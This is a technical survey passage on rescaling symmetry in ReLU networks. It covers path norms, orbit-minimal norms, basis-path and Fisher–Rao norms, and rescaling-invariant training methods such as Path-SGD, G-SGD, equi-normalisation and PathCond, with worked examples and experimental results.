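The path norm is the same throughout an orbit, but it can differ between two networks that compute the same function. The network $5\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x)$ has an $\ell_1$ path norm of 9, while the equivalent network $\max(0, x)$ has a path norm of 1. The two ramp formulas from the discussion of other symmetries, $\sigma(x) - \sigma(x-1)$ and $1 + \sigma(-x) - \sigma(1-x)$, have path norms of 3 and 4 if we count the biases.

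The path norm also gives no advantage to networks that reuse their hidden units. If a hidden unit feeds three later units, we could replace it with three copies, each feeding one of them. Each path would keep the same product of weights, so the path norm would stay the same even though the network had more weights. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, if width is unlimited, any function a ReLU network can compute can be computed with the smallest possible path norm for that function by a network in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They see this as a weakness, because people usually expect deep networks to benefit from features that many later units share.

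### The smallest max-norm on an orbit

The 2017 chapter's Lemma 4.1 connects the path norm to the max-norm. Let $d$ be the depth, meaning the number of layers of weights, which is 2 in the example. For a layered network with one output,

$$\phi_p(w) = \min_{\tilde w \sim w} \big(\mu_{p,\infty}(\tilde w)\big)^d,$$

where $\tilde w \sim w$ means that $\tilde w$ is rescaling-equivalent to $w$. The chapter states this without a proof, but a short one is possible.

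For each unit $v$, let $P_v$ be the sum of $|\text{product}|^p$ over all paths from the inputs to $v$, with $P = 1$ at the inputs themselves. Every path to $v$ arrives through some unit $a$ in the previous layer, so

$$P_v = \sum_{a \to v} |w(a \to v)|^p\, P_a.$$

At the output, $P$ equals $\phi_p^p$.

First, the path norm can't exceed the right-hand side. If the max-norm is $\mu$, the weights into any unit satisfy $\sum |w|^p \le \mu^p$, so $P_v$ is at most $\mu^p$ times the largest $P_a$ in the previous layer. After $d$ layers, $P \le \mu^{pd}$ at the output, so $\phi_p \le \mu^d$. Since $\phi_p$ is the same everywhere on the orbit, the bound also holds for the smallest $\mu$ on the orbit.

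Second, some point on the orbit reaches equality. Working forward through the layers, we rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have $\ell_p$ norm 1. The formula then gives $P_v = 1$ for every hidden unit, so the weights into the output must have norm $\phi_p$. Next, we rescale every unit in hidden layer $k$ by $\phi_p^{k/d}$. This multiplies the weights into each hidden layer by $\phi_p^{1/d}$ and divides the weights into the output by $\phi_p^{(d-1)/d}$. Every unit, including the output, now has incoming norm $\phi_p^{1/d}$, so this is the max-norm, and its $d$-th power is $\phi_p$.

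In the example with $p = 1$, the first step gives incoming weights (1/3, 2/3) and (−2/3, 1/3), with outgoing weights 9 and 3, which sum to 12. Rescaling both hidden units by $\sqrt{12}$ gives all three units an incoming norm of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$. This is the smallest max-norm on the orbit, compared with 4 and 30 in the table.

The lemma has some exceptions. We can't normalise a unit whose incoming weights are all zero, and in degenerate cases the orbit approaches the minimum but never reaches it. For example, the one-unit network with $(u, v) = (5, 0)$ has a path norm of 0, but its max-norm is positive everywhere on its orbit.

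The proof also requires all paths to have the same length, as Neyshabur and colleagues noted in 2015. It therefore doesn't cover networks with residual connections or with biases after the first hidden layer. For example, the network $f(x) = \max(0, x) + x$ has one hidden unit and a direct connection from input to output. If every weight is 1, its path norm is 2, but the square of the smallest max-norm we can reach by rescaling only the hidden unit is about 2.62.

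A network with several outputs needs a slightly different path norm, because the chapter's formula adds up the paths to all the outputs and the lemma can then fail. Suppose the example has a second output that receives 0 from unit 1 and twice the value of unit 2. The new paths have products 0, 0, −4 and 2, so $\phi_1$ rises to 18, but the smallest max-norm is still $\sqrt{12}$. Gonon and colleagues (2023) therefore define mixed path norms, which compute the $\ell_q$ path norm of each output separately and then take the $\ell_r$ norm of the results. With $r = \infty$, the mixed norm is the largest of the separate path norms, which in the example is 12 (the other is 6), and the proof above works for any number of outputs. With $r = q$, the mixed norm equals the chapter's norm.

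### The smallest sum of squares on an orbit

Weight decay has an invariant counterpart too. In a network with one hidden layer, the sum of squared weights is the sum of $n_{\text{in}}^2 + n_{\text{out}}^2$ over the hidden units, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are again a unit's incoming and outgoing norms. (Leave out any biases at the outputs, which rescaling doesn't affect.) Since $(n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}})^2$ can't be negative,

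$$\sum_h \big(n_{\text{in}}^2 + n_{\text{out}}^2\big) \;\ge\; 2\sum_h n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}.$$

Rescaling doesn't change the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when every unit has $n_{\text{in}} = n_{\text{out}}$, and we can always rescale to that point if neither norm is zero. In the example, the minimum is

$$2\,(\sqrt5 \cdot 3 + \sqrt5 \cdot 1) = 8\sqrt5 \approx 17.9,$$

which is a little below the original 20 and far below 506.09. Getting there takes factors of about 1.16 for unit 1 and 0.67 for unit 2.

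Suppose training minimises the loss plus $\frac{\gamma}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights. At a minimum, every hidden unit must be balanced, because rescaling an unbalanced unit could lower the penalty without changing the loss. The penalty then equals $\gamma\sum_h n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$. So minimising the loss with weight decay gives the same functions as minimising it with this rescaling-invariant penalty, even though weight decay itself isn't invariant.

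Neyshabur and colleagues restate this for networks with one output. If we rescale every hidden unit to have $n_{\text{in}} = 1$, the invariant penalty becomes the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights. Penalties of this kind tend to make some weights exactly zero, so weight decay can favour networks that use few of their hidden units.

The sum $\sum_h n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$ is generally not a path norm. In the example it is $4\sqrt5 \approx 8.94$, whereas $\phi_1$ is 12 and $\phi_2$ is 7.07. The sum and $\phi_1$ can also rank networks differently. A single unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 1 has a larger $\phi_1$ than a pair of units with incoming weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) and outgoing weights of 1 (7 against 6), but a smaller sum (5 against 6). Requiring rescaling invariance therefore doesn't determine which measure to use.

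One can go further and minimise over every network that computes a given function, not just over one orbit. Savarese and co-authors solved this in 2019 for functions of one input, with one hidden layer of unlimited width and no penalty on biases. The smallest possible value of $\sum_h n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$ is

$$\max\Big(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ |f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|\Big).$$

The integral is the total amount by which the slope changes. For the ramp, the slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the integral is 2, and both formulas for the ramp achieve this value. So in this setting, weight decay at its minimum penalises only a property of the function. Parhi and Nowak proved a related result for several inputs in 2021. Among the functions that best trade off fitting the data against a multi-dimensional version of this integral, at least one is a ReLU network with one hidden layer,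 no more hidden units than training examples, and an added linear term.

In deeper networks, the minimum on an orbit is still rescaling-invariant but harder to write down. One unit's outgoing weights are other units' incoming weights, so we can't balance the units one at a time. A chain with a single unit in each layer is an easy exception. If its weights are 2, 3 and 5, the sum of squares is 38, and rescaling can lower it to a minimum of about 29.0, reached when all three weights equal $30^{1/3}$.

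### Computing the path norm in one pass

A network can have too many paths for any computer to list. The 784–100–10 network has 784,000 paths that start at an input and 1,010 that start at a bias, but ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 12 million weights, has on the order of $10^{53}$ paths according to *Path-conditioned training*.

The formula for $P_v$ avoids this problem, because it computes the sum over all paths to a unit from the sums for the units before it. The whole calculation is an ordinary run of the network with different numbers:

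1. Replace every weight and bias by its absolute value raised to the power $p$.
2. Set every input to 1 and run the network.
3. Add up the outputs and take the $p$-th root.

All the values are non-negative, so the ReLUs have no effect. In the example with $p = 1$, each hidden unit has the value 3 and the output is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 3 = 12$. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the calculation took 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18 on a graphics processor.

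Max-pooling requires a change to the recipe. A max-pooling unit passes on only its largest input, but the path norm includes every path. If two paths with product 1 lead into a max-pooling unit, the unchanged recipe gives 1, while the path norm is 2. Gonon and colleagues (2023) prove that the recipe is correct if each max-pooling unit adds up its inputs instead. The path norm counts all the paths through a patch, although only one value gets through for any given image.

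Step 1 also applies to average-pooling, which is easier to overlook. Averaging four values gives each a weight of 1/4, which becomes 1/16 for $p = 2$. Residual connections have a weight of 1, so they need no change. After training, batch normalisation uses a fixed scale and shift, so it counts as ordinary weights and biases. The toolkit doesn't cover attention layers.

### Why the signs matter

The path-lifting alone doesn't determine the function. The one-unit networks with $(u, v) = (2, 3)$ and $(-2, -3)$ compute different functions, but both have a path product of 6. For a one-unit network without a bias, the formula in *Path-conditioned training* reduces to

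$$f(x) = s \max(0,\, s\,\Phi\, x),$$

where $s$ is the sign of the outgoing weight. With $\Phi = 6$, the output is $6x$ for positive $x$ if $s = 1$, and $6x$ for negative $x$ if $s = -1$. Similarly, reversing the signs of all three weights of unit 1 in the example leaves the path-lifting at (3, 6, −2, 1), but changes the output at (1, 1) from 9 to 0.

In a fully connected network with no zero weights, the path-lifting and the signs of the weights together determine the weights up to rescaling. Suppose two weight vectors have the same signs and the same path-lifting. For each hidden unit, the ratio of the second network's weight product to the first's is the same along every route from an input to that unit, because all these routes can be extended to the output in the same way and the full products agree. Rescaling each hidden unit by its ratio turns the first weight vector into the second.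 The only other way to change the weights without changing the path-lifting is to reverse the signs of all weights into and out of a hidden unit. This can be done at any subset of the $H$ hidden units, so each path-lifting belongs to exactly $2^H$ orbits.

Once the signs agree, the path-lifting also gives a useful distance between networks. Gonon and colleagues (2024) prove that if no weight has opposite signs in $w$ and $w'$, then for every input $x$

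$$\|f_w(x) - f_{w'}(x)\|_1 \;\le\; \max(1, \|x\|_\infty)\; \|\Phi(w) - \Phi(w')\|_1.$$

The ordinary distance between weight vectors is a poor substitute for the distance between path-liftings. The original example and the version with unit 1 rescaled by 10 are about 20.3 apart in weight space, but their path-liftings are identical. If we instead set unit 2's outgoing weight to zero, the path-lifting changes by $2 + 1 = 3$. At $x = (-1, 1)$ the output falls from 6 to 3, the largest change the theorem allows.

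This suggests a way to measure the size of a single weight, which is useful for pruning, where unimportant weights are removed to make a network smaller. Pruning usually removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. After rescaling unit 1 by 10, the smallest weight in the example is unit 1's outgoing weight of 0.3, but removing it would disable the whole unit, whose paths contribute 9 of the 12 in $\phi_1$. Gonon and colleagues instead measure each weight by the total size of the paths that pass through it. This criterion would first remove the weight from input 2 to unit 2, which contributes only 1 however the network is rescaled.

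The researchers tested the new pruning criterion on ResNet-18, trained on the large image collection ImageNet. They removed between 10% and 80% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. The new criterion gave the same test accuracy as the usual one. But when they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, the usual criterion chose different weights and accuracy dropped sharply. The new criterion still chose the same weights.

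### Products of layer norms

Many generalisation bounds use the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Rescaling every unit of a hidden layer by the same factor doesn't change this product, but rescaling a single unit can. Suppose we measure each layer by the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the weights into any of its units:

| Weights | First layer | Second layer | Product | $\phi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
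| Original | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Both hidden units rescaled by 10 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 12 |
| Only unit 1 rescaled by 10 | 30 | 1.3 | 39 | 12 |

Other layer norms have the same problem. The squared weights add up to 10 in each layer of the original network, so rescaling the whole hidden layer by a single factor can't reduce the total of 20. Rescaling the two hidden units separately reduces it to 17.9.

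The path norm is never larger than the product in the table, by the same argument as in the first half of the proof of Lemma 4.1. Gonon and colleagues (2023) extend this inequality to networks that don't have clear layers, and show that the two sides are equal after normalising each hidden unit.

Without normalisation, the product of the layer norms can exceed the path norm by any amount. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weight $M$ and outgoing weight 0, and another has incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight $M$. The weights along each path multiply to 0, so the path norm is 0 and the network always outputs 0. But each layer has norm $M$, so the product of the layer norms is $M^2$. This product combines the large weight into one unit with the large weight out of the other, although no path contains both.

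### The basis-path norm

Path products aren't independent of one another. Take three inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, and let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the product along the path from input $i$ to output $j$. There are six paths but only five weights, and

$$\Phi_{22} = \frac{\Phi_{12}\,\Phi_{21}}{\Phi_{11}}.$$

Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, argue that the path norm measures capacity inaccurately because it treats paths as separate even when the values of some can be calculated from others. Their alternative uses only a set of basis paths, whose values can be multiplied and divided to give those of all the other paths.

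Constructing the set of basis paths in a network with one hidden layer starts with choosing one incoming and one outgoing weight for each hidden unit as "skeleton" weights. The basis paths are those with at most one non-skeleton weight. A network with $D$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and $K$ outputs has $H(D + K - 1)$ basis paths, which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Without its biases, the 784–100–10 network has 79,300 basis paths out of 784,000 paths in total.

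Paths made up entirely of skeleton weights only ever appear in denominators, like $\Phi_{11}$ above, so the other products can become huge if these are close to zero. The basis-path norm therefore uses the logarithm for them, which penalises very small values as well as large ones:

$$\max\big\{\,|\ln|\Phi_i||\ \text{for skeleton-only paths},\ \ |\Phi_j|\ \text{for the other basis paths}\,\big\}.$$

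Rescaling doesn't affect this norm, but renumbering the hidden units can. All four paths in the example are basis paths. Zheng and colleagues choose the skeleton by position, so it contains the weights from input 1 to unit 1 and from input 2 to unit 2. The skeleton-only products are 3 and 1, the others are 6 and −2, and the norm is 6. If we swap the two hidden units, the skeleton-only products are −2 and 6, the others are 1 and 3, and the norm is 3. The norm is also infinite whenever a skeleton-only path contains a zero weight, so it is awkward to use for pruned networks.

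### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang and co-authors proposed the Fisher–Rao norm in 2017. Unlike the other measures, it depends on the data as well as the weights. If $\ell$ is the loss on a random example, its square is

$$\|w\|_{\text{FR}}^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_e w_e \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_e}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all the weights. Multiplying a weight by $c$ through rescaling divides its gradient by $c$, so every term in the sum stays the same.

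For a ReLU network of depth $d$ with no biases and one output, the norm has a simpler form. Multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^d$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives $\sum_e w_e\, \partial f/\partial w_e = d f$. Therefore

$$\|w\|_{\text{FR}}^2 = d^2\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(f\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side depends only on the depth, the data and the function the network computes. So the networks $5\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x)$ have the same Fisher–Rao norm, even though their path norms are 9 and 1.

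But the factor $\partial \ell/\partial f$ also makes the norm depend on how well the network fits the data. With squared error, this factor is zero on every example that the network fits exactly. If the average runs over the training examples and their labels, every network with zero training loss therefore has a Fisher–Rao norm of 0, and the norm can't be used to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. We can avoid this by drawing the labels from the network's own predicted distribution, as in the statistical definition of Fisher information. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 around the prediction, the norm is then $d$ times the root-mean-square output.

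## Do optimisers that ignore rescaling train networks better?

Several methods that remove or reduce the effect of rescaling have trained small image classifiers faster or more accurately than SGD, but it is much less clear that invariance was the reason. An optimiser can be made rescaling-invariant in many ways, which lead to different updates. For example, we could move the network to the point of its orbit with the smallest sum of squared weights before every step of gradient descent. Two equivalent networks would then always take the same step. This would also be true if we moved them to any other agreed point of the orbit, even one from which gradient descent trains very badly.

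### Path-SGD

Gradient descent isn't invariant because it measures how far it moves by the Euclidean distance between weight vectors. Each step minimises

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla L(w_t),\, w\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - w_t\|_2^2.$$

The first term favours steps that reduce the loss, and the second penalises large steps. In Path-SGD, Neyshabur and colleagues replace the second term with the distance between path-liftings, $\frac12\|\Phi(w) - \Phi(w_t)\|_p^2$, which rescaling can't change.

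The exact minimum is hard to compute because each path product involves several weights. They therefore work out the best step for each weight as if all the others stayed fixed, and then take all the steps at once. If only the weight $w_e$ changes, each path through $e$ changes by $w_e - w_{e,t}$ times the product of the path's other weights. The penalty becomes $\frac12\gamma_e(w_e - w_{e,t})^2$, with

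$$\gamma_e = \Big(\sum_{\text{paths through } e} |\text{product of the other weights}|^p\Big)^{2/p}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the Path-SGD update:

$$w_e \leftarrow w_e - \frac{\eta}{\gamma_e}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_e}.$$

Two sweeps through the network are enough to compute every $\gamma_e$. The forward sweep computes $P_v$, the sum over paths from the inputs to $v$, as for the path norm. The backward sweep computes $Q_v$, the matching sum over paths from $v$ to the outputs. For the weight from $a$ to $b$, $\gamma = (P_a Q_b)^{2/p}$. This adds about as much work as one more training example per batch, or roughly 1% for batches of 100.

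Take the network $3\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2) + \max(0, -2x_1 + x_2)$ again, with $p = 2$, the value that Neyshabur and colleagues used in their experiments:

| Weights | $\gamma$, original network | $\gamma$, unit 1 rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Into unit 1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Out of unit 1 | 5 | 500 |
| Into unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Out of unit 2 | 5 | 5 |

After the rescaling, Path-SGD divides the gradients of unit 1's incoming weights by a number 100 times smaller than before.

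To prove that this is the right correction, suppose we rescale a hidden unit $h$ by $c$, and let $e$ be a weight into $h$. The weight becomes $c$ times larger and its gradient $c$ times smaller. Every path through $e$ leaves $h$ along an outgoing weight, which is now $c$ times smaller, so $\gamma_e$ falls by a factor of $c^2$. The step becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{\gamma_e/c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_e} = c\cdot\frac{\eta}{\gamma_e}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_e}.$$

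The weight and its step are both $c$ times as large as in the original network, so the updated weight is too. The same argument applies to weights out of $h$, with $1/c$ in place of $c$. All other weights and their steps are the same in both networks, because any path through $h$ contains one weight into $h$ and one out of it, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. The two networks are therefore still rescaling-equivalent after the step.

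In the proof printed in both the 2015 paper and the 2017 chapter, Neyshabur and colleagues mistakenly write that the gradient of an incoming weight is the same in both networks. It should be $c$ times smaller. With an equal gradient, the step would grow by $c^2$ and the proof would fail. Their last line still has the correct factor of $c$, and the theorem is true.

Invariance doesn't prevent steps that are too large. In the one-unit network $v \cdot \max(0, ux)$ at $x = 1$, let $q$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Exact steepest descent on the path product would change the output from $uv$ to $uv - \eta q$. Path-SGD changes $u$ by $-\eta q/v$ and $v$ by $-\eta q/u$, which gives

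$$uv - 2\eta q + \frac{\eta^2q^2}{uv}.$$

For small steps, the output moves twice as far as it should, because each weight makes the whole change by itself. With $q = -1$ and a step size of 0.001, the output goes from 0.01 to 0.0121 whether the weights start at (0.1, 0.1) or (100, 0.0001). With a step size of 1, it would jump to about 102 in both cases, so Path-SGD can treat the two networks identically and still update both badly.

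### Path-SGD in experiments

Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with SGD and AdaGrad on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs with 100 labels) and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View). The networks again had two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. The researchers trained each network with and without dropout, which here switches off a random half of the units at each step.

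Path-SGD's training curves from the balanced and unbalanced starts were identical, although the unbalanced start had severely impaired SGD and AdaGrad. From balanced starts without dropout, Path-SGD often reached the same loss in fewer epochs than the other two methods. Its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, although SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, Path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST and also generalised better.

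These results support the general idea of implicit regularisation. If two optimisers both reach zero training error but end with different test errors, the optimiser must have influenced which solution training reached. The results are weaker evidence that Path-SGD generalises well because it favours small path norms. Neyshabur and colleagues plotted the loss and the errors, but not the path norms of the trained networks. They also chose each step size by how quickly the validation error reached its minimum, and the step size can affect which solution training finds.

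In 2015 they wrote that the test errors "could also imply" better implicit regularisation, but by the 2017 chapter they wrote that the plots "demonstrate" it. The chapter used dropout for CIFAR-100 and doesn't mention that SGD had generalised slightly better on that dataset without dropout.

They did not test Path-SGD with momentum, AdaGrad or Adam, or on deep convolutional networks, though they expected it to help in all these cases. Two other groups later ran it on fully connected networks, with conflicting results. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *G-SGD*, found it as good as SGD or better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, tried it on an MNIST auto-encoder, which compresses each image into 30 numbers and then reconstructs it. Path-SGD did so poorly that they left it off their plots.

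### Gradient descent on path products

Path-SGD overshoots because it updates weights one at a time when it really wants to control their products. G-SGD updates the products themselves. There are far too many paths to update all of them, so Meng and colleagues update only a set of basis paths, like the one in the basis-path norm. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every weight in the usual way.
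2. Use the chain rule in reverse to get the gradient for every basis-path product. This is cheap because each non-skeleton weight lies on only one basis path.
3. Take a gradient step on the products.
4. Find weights that give the new products. One weight per hidden unit keeps its initial value throughout training, which determines the rest.

The one-unit network has only one path. If $u$ stays fixed, only $v$ changes, and a step of size 0.001 raises the output from 0.01 to exactly 0.011 for both starting points.

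Meng and colleagues trained 34-layer convolutional networks, with and without residual connections, and averaged the test error over five runs:

| Network | Dataset | SGD | G-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | CIFAR-10 | 7.76% | 7.00% |
| Plain | CIFAR-100 | 36.41% | 30.74% |
| Residual | CIFAR-10 | 7.13% | 6.66% |
| Residual | CIFAR-100 | 28.60% | 27.74% |

Residual connections remove much of the rescaling symmetry, so Meng and colleagues applied G-SGD separately within each residual block. The gains were smaller there, as expected if rescaling was the problem. But residual networks are also easier to train, which leaves less room for any new optimiser to help. In another experiment, on small images of clothing, the advantage of G-SGD shrank as the hidden layers got wider. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of redundant dimensions in wide networks, but wide networks are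 also easier to fit.

Like the basis-path norm, G-SGD depends on an arbitrary choice of basis paths. Gradient descent takes different steps in different coordinates, so renumbering the hidden units can change the course of training, even though rescaling them can't.

### Moving along the orbit during training

One can also keep ordinary SGD and move the network to a better point of its orbit between steps. In equi-normalisation, Stock and colleagues go through the hidden layers in order and rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing norms are equal. Balancing one layer unbalances the layer before it, but they prove that repeated cycles converge to the unique point of the orbit with the smallest sum of squared weights if every hidden unit has a non-zero weight on each side. For the chain of weights 2, 3 and 5, the sum falls from 38 to 30.49 after one cycle and 29.06 after two, and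 the minimum is 28.96.

During training, they run one cycle after each SGD step. They tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and compared it with batch normalisation and with group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels within a single image. The table shows test accuracy for different batch sizes.

| Batch size | No normalisation | Equi-normalisation | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
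|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 66.20% | 69.70% | 68.01% | 68.94% |
| 64 | 68.60% | 70.10% | 69.38% | 68.90% |
| 128 | 69.20% | 71.03% | 70.83% | 70.69% |
| 256 | 69.58% | 71.14% | 71.37% | 70.64% |

The networks in the first two columns did have one batch normalisation layer, after the output. Equi-normalisation beat the unnormalised network at every batch size, by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The results on the deeper ResNet-50 were unsatisfactory. The method needed residual connections with learned weights, and these made ResNet-50 hard to train without batch normalisation.

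Teleportation also jumps between equivalent networks, but it looks for the point with the largest gradient. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, do this at a few chosen moments and use gradient descent the rest of the time. The reason to want a large gradient is a standard bound, which *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) states as

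$$L(w_{t+1}) \le L(w_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2.$$

It holds for step sizes up to $1/M$, where $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change.

For rescaling, maximising the gradient is the opposite of equi-normalisation. In the one-unit network the gradient has norm $|q|\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, so the balanced point has the smallest gradient on the orbit. The norm grows without limit as the weights become more unbalanced, so there is no largest gradient. A larger gradient isn't necessarily better either. Near the solutions $uv = 1$, $M$ is about $u^2 + v^2$, so the largest safe step shrinks by the same factor as the squared gradient grows. With that step, the bound guarantees a decrease of about $q^2/2$ everywhere on the orbit. Teleporting by rescaling would help in this example only if the step size were too small to begin with.

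Zhao and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using other symmetries. For networks with invertible activations such as leaky ReLU, they use transformations that mix a layer's hidden units but preserve the outputs on the current data. Unlike rescaling, these transformations can change the outputs on new inputs and so affect the test error directly. In their experiments, teleportation sped up gradient descent and AdaGrad on small regression problems and on MNIST.

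They also prove that the benefit can last beyond the first step, under a demanding condition. Suppose the gradient's norm can change by at most $M$ times the distance moved. If teleportation increases the norm by a factor of at least $\big(\frac{1+\eta M}{1-\eta M}\big)^T$, then after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ the gradient is guaranteed to be at least as large as it would have been without teleportation. With $\eta M = 0.1$ and ten steps, that factor is 7.4.

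Soft gauge fixing acts more gradually, because Terin's penalty makes gradient descent itself pull each unit towards balance. On the same small regression problem as before, a penalty of medium strength kept training stable at a step size of 0.02, where ordinary training became unstable:

| Step size | Validation error, no penalty | Validation error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.515 | 0.525 |
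| 0.01 | 0.517 | 0.542 |
| 0.02 | 0.521 (unstable) | 0.568 |

The penalty made the error worse at all three step sizes, including the one where it stabilised training.

### PathCond

Minimising the weights and maximising the gradient are both rules of thumb. In *Path-conditioned training* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval instead try to derive the best point on the orbit from how gradient descent changes the path products. They call the method PathCond.

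Under gradient flow, the weights move with velocity $-\nabla L(w)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the path products with respect to the weights, and write the loss locally as a function $\ell(\Phi)$ of the path products. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -P\,\nabla \ell(\Phi), \qquad P = JJ^\top.$$

The matrix $P$ is the path kernel. Rescaling changes $P$ but not $\Phi$ or $\nabla\ell(\Phi)$, so it affects training only through $P$. If $P$ were the identity, training the weights would amount to plain gradient descent on the path products. PathCond therefore rescales the weights to bring $P$ as close as possible to a multiple of the identity.

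$P$ has one row for every path, so nobody could store it for a realistic network. But $J^\top J$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues and only one row per weight, and the final criterion needs only its diagonal. The diagonal entry for a weight $e$ is the sum, over the paths through $e$, of the squared product of the other weights. This is exactly Path-SGD's $\gamma_e$ for $p = 2$. For a network with $S$ parameters, PathCond chooses the rescaling factors that minimise

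$$F = S\log\Big(\sum_e \gamma_e\Big) - \sum_e \log\gamma_e.$$

Up to a constant, $F$ is $S$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the $\gamma_e$ to their geometric mean. That ratio is 1 if all the $\gamma_e$ are equal and larger otherwise. So PathCond makes Path-SGD's scaling factors as equal as it can. If they were all equal, Path-SGD and gradient descent would differ only in their step size.

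This problem is easy to solve because $F$ is convex in the logarithms of the rescaling factors. The algorithm adjusts one hidden unit at a time by solving a quadratic equation, and it usually needs fewer than ten passes through the network. In the two-unit example, it rescales unit 1 by about 1.22 and unit 2 by 0.57, which lowers the ratio of the means from 1.41 to 1.13. Minimising the sum of squared weights gave factors of 1.16 and 0.67, so the two criteria give different points on the orbit.

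The derivation has a gap because it measures the distance to the identity with the logarithm of a determinant, which requires $J^\top J$ to be invertible. This matrix is never invertible in a network with hidden units, because moving the weights along a rescaling direction leaves every path product unchanged. Lebeurrier and colleagues note that the matrix is generally singular but still use the formula as a practical criterion.

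PathCond is applied once, before training with ordinary SGD. The first experiment used fully connected networks with two to eight hidden layers of 500 units on CIFAR-10. PathCond reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs than the usual initialisation. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. Equi-normalisation gave no speed-up.

This result is complicated by the fact that the rescaled network was probably not quite equivalent to the original. Each hidden linear layer was followed by a batch normalisation layer, whose parameters PathCond doesn't rescale. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of a unit's incoming weights, so dividing the outgoing weights changes what the network computes during training.

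The second experiment avoids this problem, because its convolutional network had only one batch normalisation layer, after the output. On CIFAR-10, PathCond reached a best test accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% for both the standard initialisation and equi-normalisation. However, this gain was over a fairly weak training recipe. All three methods used a fixed step size of 0.001. Stock and colleagues had trained the same architecture with larger step sizes, momentum and randomly cropped and flipped images, and their baseline reached 88.94% without special rescaling.

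Lebeurrier and colleagues found that PathCond helped most at small step sizes. With larger ones, the convolutional network's results approached the baseline, and PathCond's performance in the fully connected networks got worse. This fits their theory, which assumes very small steps. But part of the benefit may come from PathCond making some layers learn faster, which a better choice of step size could also achieve.

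PathCond should have little effect in a wide network with a standard initialisation and equally wide layers. The expected value of $\gamma_e$ for a weight in layer $k$ of such a network is $1 + k/n$, where $n$ is the width, so these values are already nearly equal. The values vary much more if the layers have different widths or the initial weights are very small. In MNIST auto-encoders, PathCond lowered the final training loss at every level of compression tested, and its effect was larger when the layers narrowed more sharply.

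Computing the rescaling took 22% to 103% as long as one training epoch, depending on the architecture, so it adds at most about 1% to the time of a 100-epoch run. PathCond also sped up training in GELU networks, where rescaling preserves the function only approximately. The benefit therefore doesn't require an exact symmetry, which suggests that PathCond works mainly by improving the initialisation.

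### Evidence from larger networks

Only Stock and colleagues used ImageNet, the largest dataset in any of these experiments. Lebeurrier and colleagues timed PathCond on ResNet-18 but reported training gains only for networks with fewer than four million parameters. They left Adam, Muon, Shampoo and transformers to future work.

In the experiment on a language model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaling pairs of matrices made later training worse, which shows that the position on the orbit can matter at a larger scale. But the experiment compared a deliberately rescaled model with a normal one. An invariant optimiser would have protected the rescaled model, but the result doesn't show whether such an optimiser would have trained the normal one better than AdamW does.

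Transformers would also need more than rescaling invariance. Their attention layers have a much larger matrix symmetry, and most of it would still affect an optimiser that ignored only rescaling.

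## Does rescaling refute the claim that flat minima generalise?

Rescaling refutes the simplest version of the claim, because it can make almost any solution as sharp as we like without changing its predictions. Among the solutions training finds, the flatter ones may still do better on new data. Several researchers have answered the objection by redefining flatness so that rescaling can't affect it, but the most widely tested of these new measures has predicted generalisation poorly in large networks.

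### Three ways to measure flatness

A minimiser is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minimisers should generalise better. The weights at a flat minimiser can be specified less precisely, so the network has a shorter description, and networks with short descriptions tend to overfit less. Another common argument is that the loss on new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Keskar and co-authors revived the idea in 2016 with experiments in which SGD with large batches ended at sharper minimisers and generalised worse.

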